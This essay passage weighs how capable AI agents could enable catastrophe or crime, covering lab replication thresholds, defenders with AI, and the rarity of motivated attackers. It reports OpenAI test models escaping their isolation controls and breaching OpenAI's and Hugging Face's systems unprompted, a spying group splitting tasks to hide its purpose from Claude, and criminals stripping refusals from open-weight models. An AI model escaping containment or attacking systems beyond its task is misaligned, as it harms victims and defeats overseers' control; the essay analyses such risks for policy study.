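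Self-sustaining agents get less attention. OpenAI includes replication among its "Research Categories", which it studies without setting a threshold, and says that the threat models are not yet mature. Its definition includes agents that replicate because someone told them to. None of the seven levels Rijo lists for Google is about replication. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems applies whether somebody directs the system to do harm "deliberately or inadvertently", but it covers only AI that an organisation relies on heavily and trusts with sensitive assets, which excludes an agent that a stranger runs at home.

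Anthropic once set its autonomy tests by task length, using a 2024 benchmark of "tasks taking an expert 2-8 hours" (Anthropic, 2026). Agents have since passed that length on METR's tasks but still can't look after themselves for months, so task length alone was a poor guide to this kind of harm.

The companies also must choose what to compare a model with. OpenAI compares its help for novices with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares with a world that has no generative AI. These fixed baselines keep a threshold from becoming harder to reach just because free models improve. But when Google decides whether to release a model, it considers what others already offer. If similar models are available with few safeguards, it reasons that one more probably adds little risk. That may be right for each release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the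 standard for all of them.

### Laboratories, materials and other people

A person who wants to kill thousands may need a laboratory, rare materials and other people, none of which comes with a language model.

This objection is largely right about weapons. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, explains why hacking threats have arrived sooner than others. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, and AI training rewards skills that are easy to check, as hacking is. Laboratory work has to be done partly away from computers, and its results are harder to check.

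The best answer to the objection that an agent can't do physical work is that its owner can. Axios reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had rated ChatGPT Agent, released that July, as High for biological risk. Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. So since mid-2025 OpenAI has not treated lack of knowledge as a reliable barrier, and relies on safeguards instead. But a person who spends a year learning to grow a pathogen contributes a great deal of skill and work as well as intent.

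Automation could eventually make that person unnecessary. The second half of OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology describes a model that can produce a biological threat from start to finish by itself, given the right tools and equipment. Astra's Critical rating was for hacking, so OpenAI had evidently not found this ability in any of its models by September 2026.

An agent could also hire people, though each one might go to the police. If it needed ten helpers and each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that none did would be 35 per cent. The agent could divide the work so that no helper saw its purpose, as the Chinese spying group did with Claude, but a delivery of dangerous materials is harder to disguise than a piece of code.

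Attacks on software avoid most of these obstacles, and a large enough attack would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm through economic damage alone. The need for laboratories is a good reason to expect that causing human extinction will remain much harder than theft. But it does little to protect power companies or hospitals, where computers already control physical equipment and an attacker would not need to build it.

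### Defenders have AI too

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter summarised Bengio's argument about rogue AI. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that a superhuman rogue AI would have to defeat a humanity with superhuman or nearly superhuman AIs of its own, rather than the humanity of 2023. The reader had heard this objection more than any other from sceptics who thought human-level AI was possible.

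Another reader offered two replies. If AI began to improve AI, progress might be so fast that the rogue system appeared before defenders had anything comparable. The reader also questioned whether a defending AI would stay ahead of a rogue one, since it would have to be safe, which would presumably make it more limited.

The first reply is weak when a person launches the agent, because that person usually has a model that is on public sale or free to download, while selected defenders get the best models months earlier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls this period a "defender's window" and the advantage "meaningful but potentially temporary". OpenAI was reporting the two V8 flaws to the software's maintainers before it released Astra.

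The second reply has held up better. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work to repair weaknesses. The company also warned users that safety checks might interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. A criminal who has removed the refusals from an open-weight model faces neither problem. OpenAI's remedy is a programme called Daybreak Blue, which gives defenders fuller access, but only a small group of testers could use it at launch.

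*The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used agents at every stage of an attack, from choosing a target to taking its data. These groups already had skilled hackers, though.

The Hugging Face incident is more troubling. During tests of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems and Hugging Face's. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Both victims were AI companies with plenty of AI for defence. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach, but the test models ran with reduced ones. Somebody who runs an open-weight model at home, like the testers, doesn't have to use the safeguards of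 a public product.

We can learn little from AISI's tests about a contest in which both sides have AI, because nobody was defending the simulated networks. Defenders with AI would probably make a catastrophe less likely without making crime rare. If 10,000 companies use AI to repair their systems and 99 per cent succeed, 100 remain vulnerable, which is enough for a thief. But an attacker who needs to break into one particular power company would usually fail. In biology, defenders would also have to manufacture and distribute any cure the AI designed.

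### People with the will and the patience are rare

Bengio accepted in 2023 that the hatred, delusions and psychotic episodes behind mass violence are "somewhat rare". Even fewer of the people affected could stick to a difficult project for a year. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may therefore be much larger than the number of people who would make a serious attempt.

Few people want to cause a catastrophe, and that rarity is a real protection, though it doesn't prevent theft, since plenty of people want money. Part of the protection comes from how few of those who want a catastrophe would persist through the work, and a good agent could remove that part. Suppose one person in ten million wants a catastrophe, which is about 800 people worldwide. If an attempt takes a year of hard work and only one in a hundred of them would persist, there are eight attempts. If each has a 1 per cent chance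 of success, the chance that any succeeds is under 8 per cent. If an agent reduced the work to an evening, all 800 might try, and at the same 1 per cent chance each, at least one success would be almost certain if the attempts were independent.

These numbers are invented, and correlated failures would lower the last figure considerably. They still show that an agent can make the world more dangerous without becoming any better at the attack itself, just by doing the tedious parts without getting bored or losing its nerve.

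An owner who wants an agent to do harm still needs the patience to obtain a capable model, remove its refusals, break a vague goal into useful tasks and correct the agent when it misunderstands them. ChaosGPT's owner did almost none of this. People who want to kill thousands and would also do this work are rare, which is still a good reason to expect few competent attempts in the next year or so. It is a much weaker reason to expect few a decade from now, because better agents will do more of the work themselves.

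### Would better agents make more people try?

In Singer's formula, capability and intent are separate factors that are multiplied together. If better agents also encourage people to attack, both rise. An agent that became ten times as capable and attracted five times as many attackers would increase the threat fiftyfold.

More people might try to do harm even if no one's wishes changed. Many people may want to do something terrible but never begin because they know they would fail. Intent here means a wish that someone expresses as an agent's goal, so these people start to count when they decide an attempt is worth making. Cheaper attacks also make smaller companies worth robbing, so existing criminals have a reason to attack more often. A widely reported success might inspire imitators, though the evidence from terrorism is mixed.

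However, a would-be attacker may give up after an early refusal, and others may never ask for help because they expect the developer to report them. OpenAI's stricter treatment of risky accounts should discourage casual attackers more than determined ones.

The known cases don't settle whether agents lead more people to attempt harm. State hackers and extortion gangs wanted the same things before they had agents. The rising risk scores of Anthropic's banned accounts don't show how many of the account holders would otherwise have done nothing. An increase in attempted theft seems very likely, because the motive is common and agents have made it easier. For catastrophes, even a large proportional increase could be only a handful of people, too few for anyone to notice until one of them succeeded.
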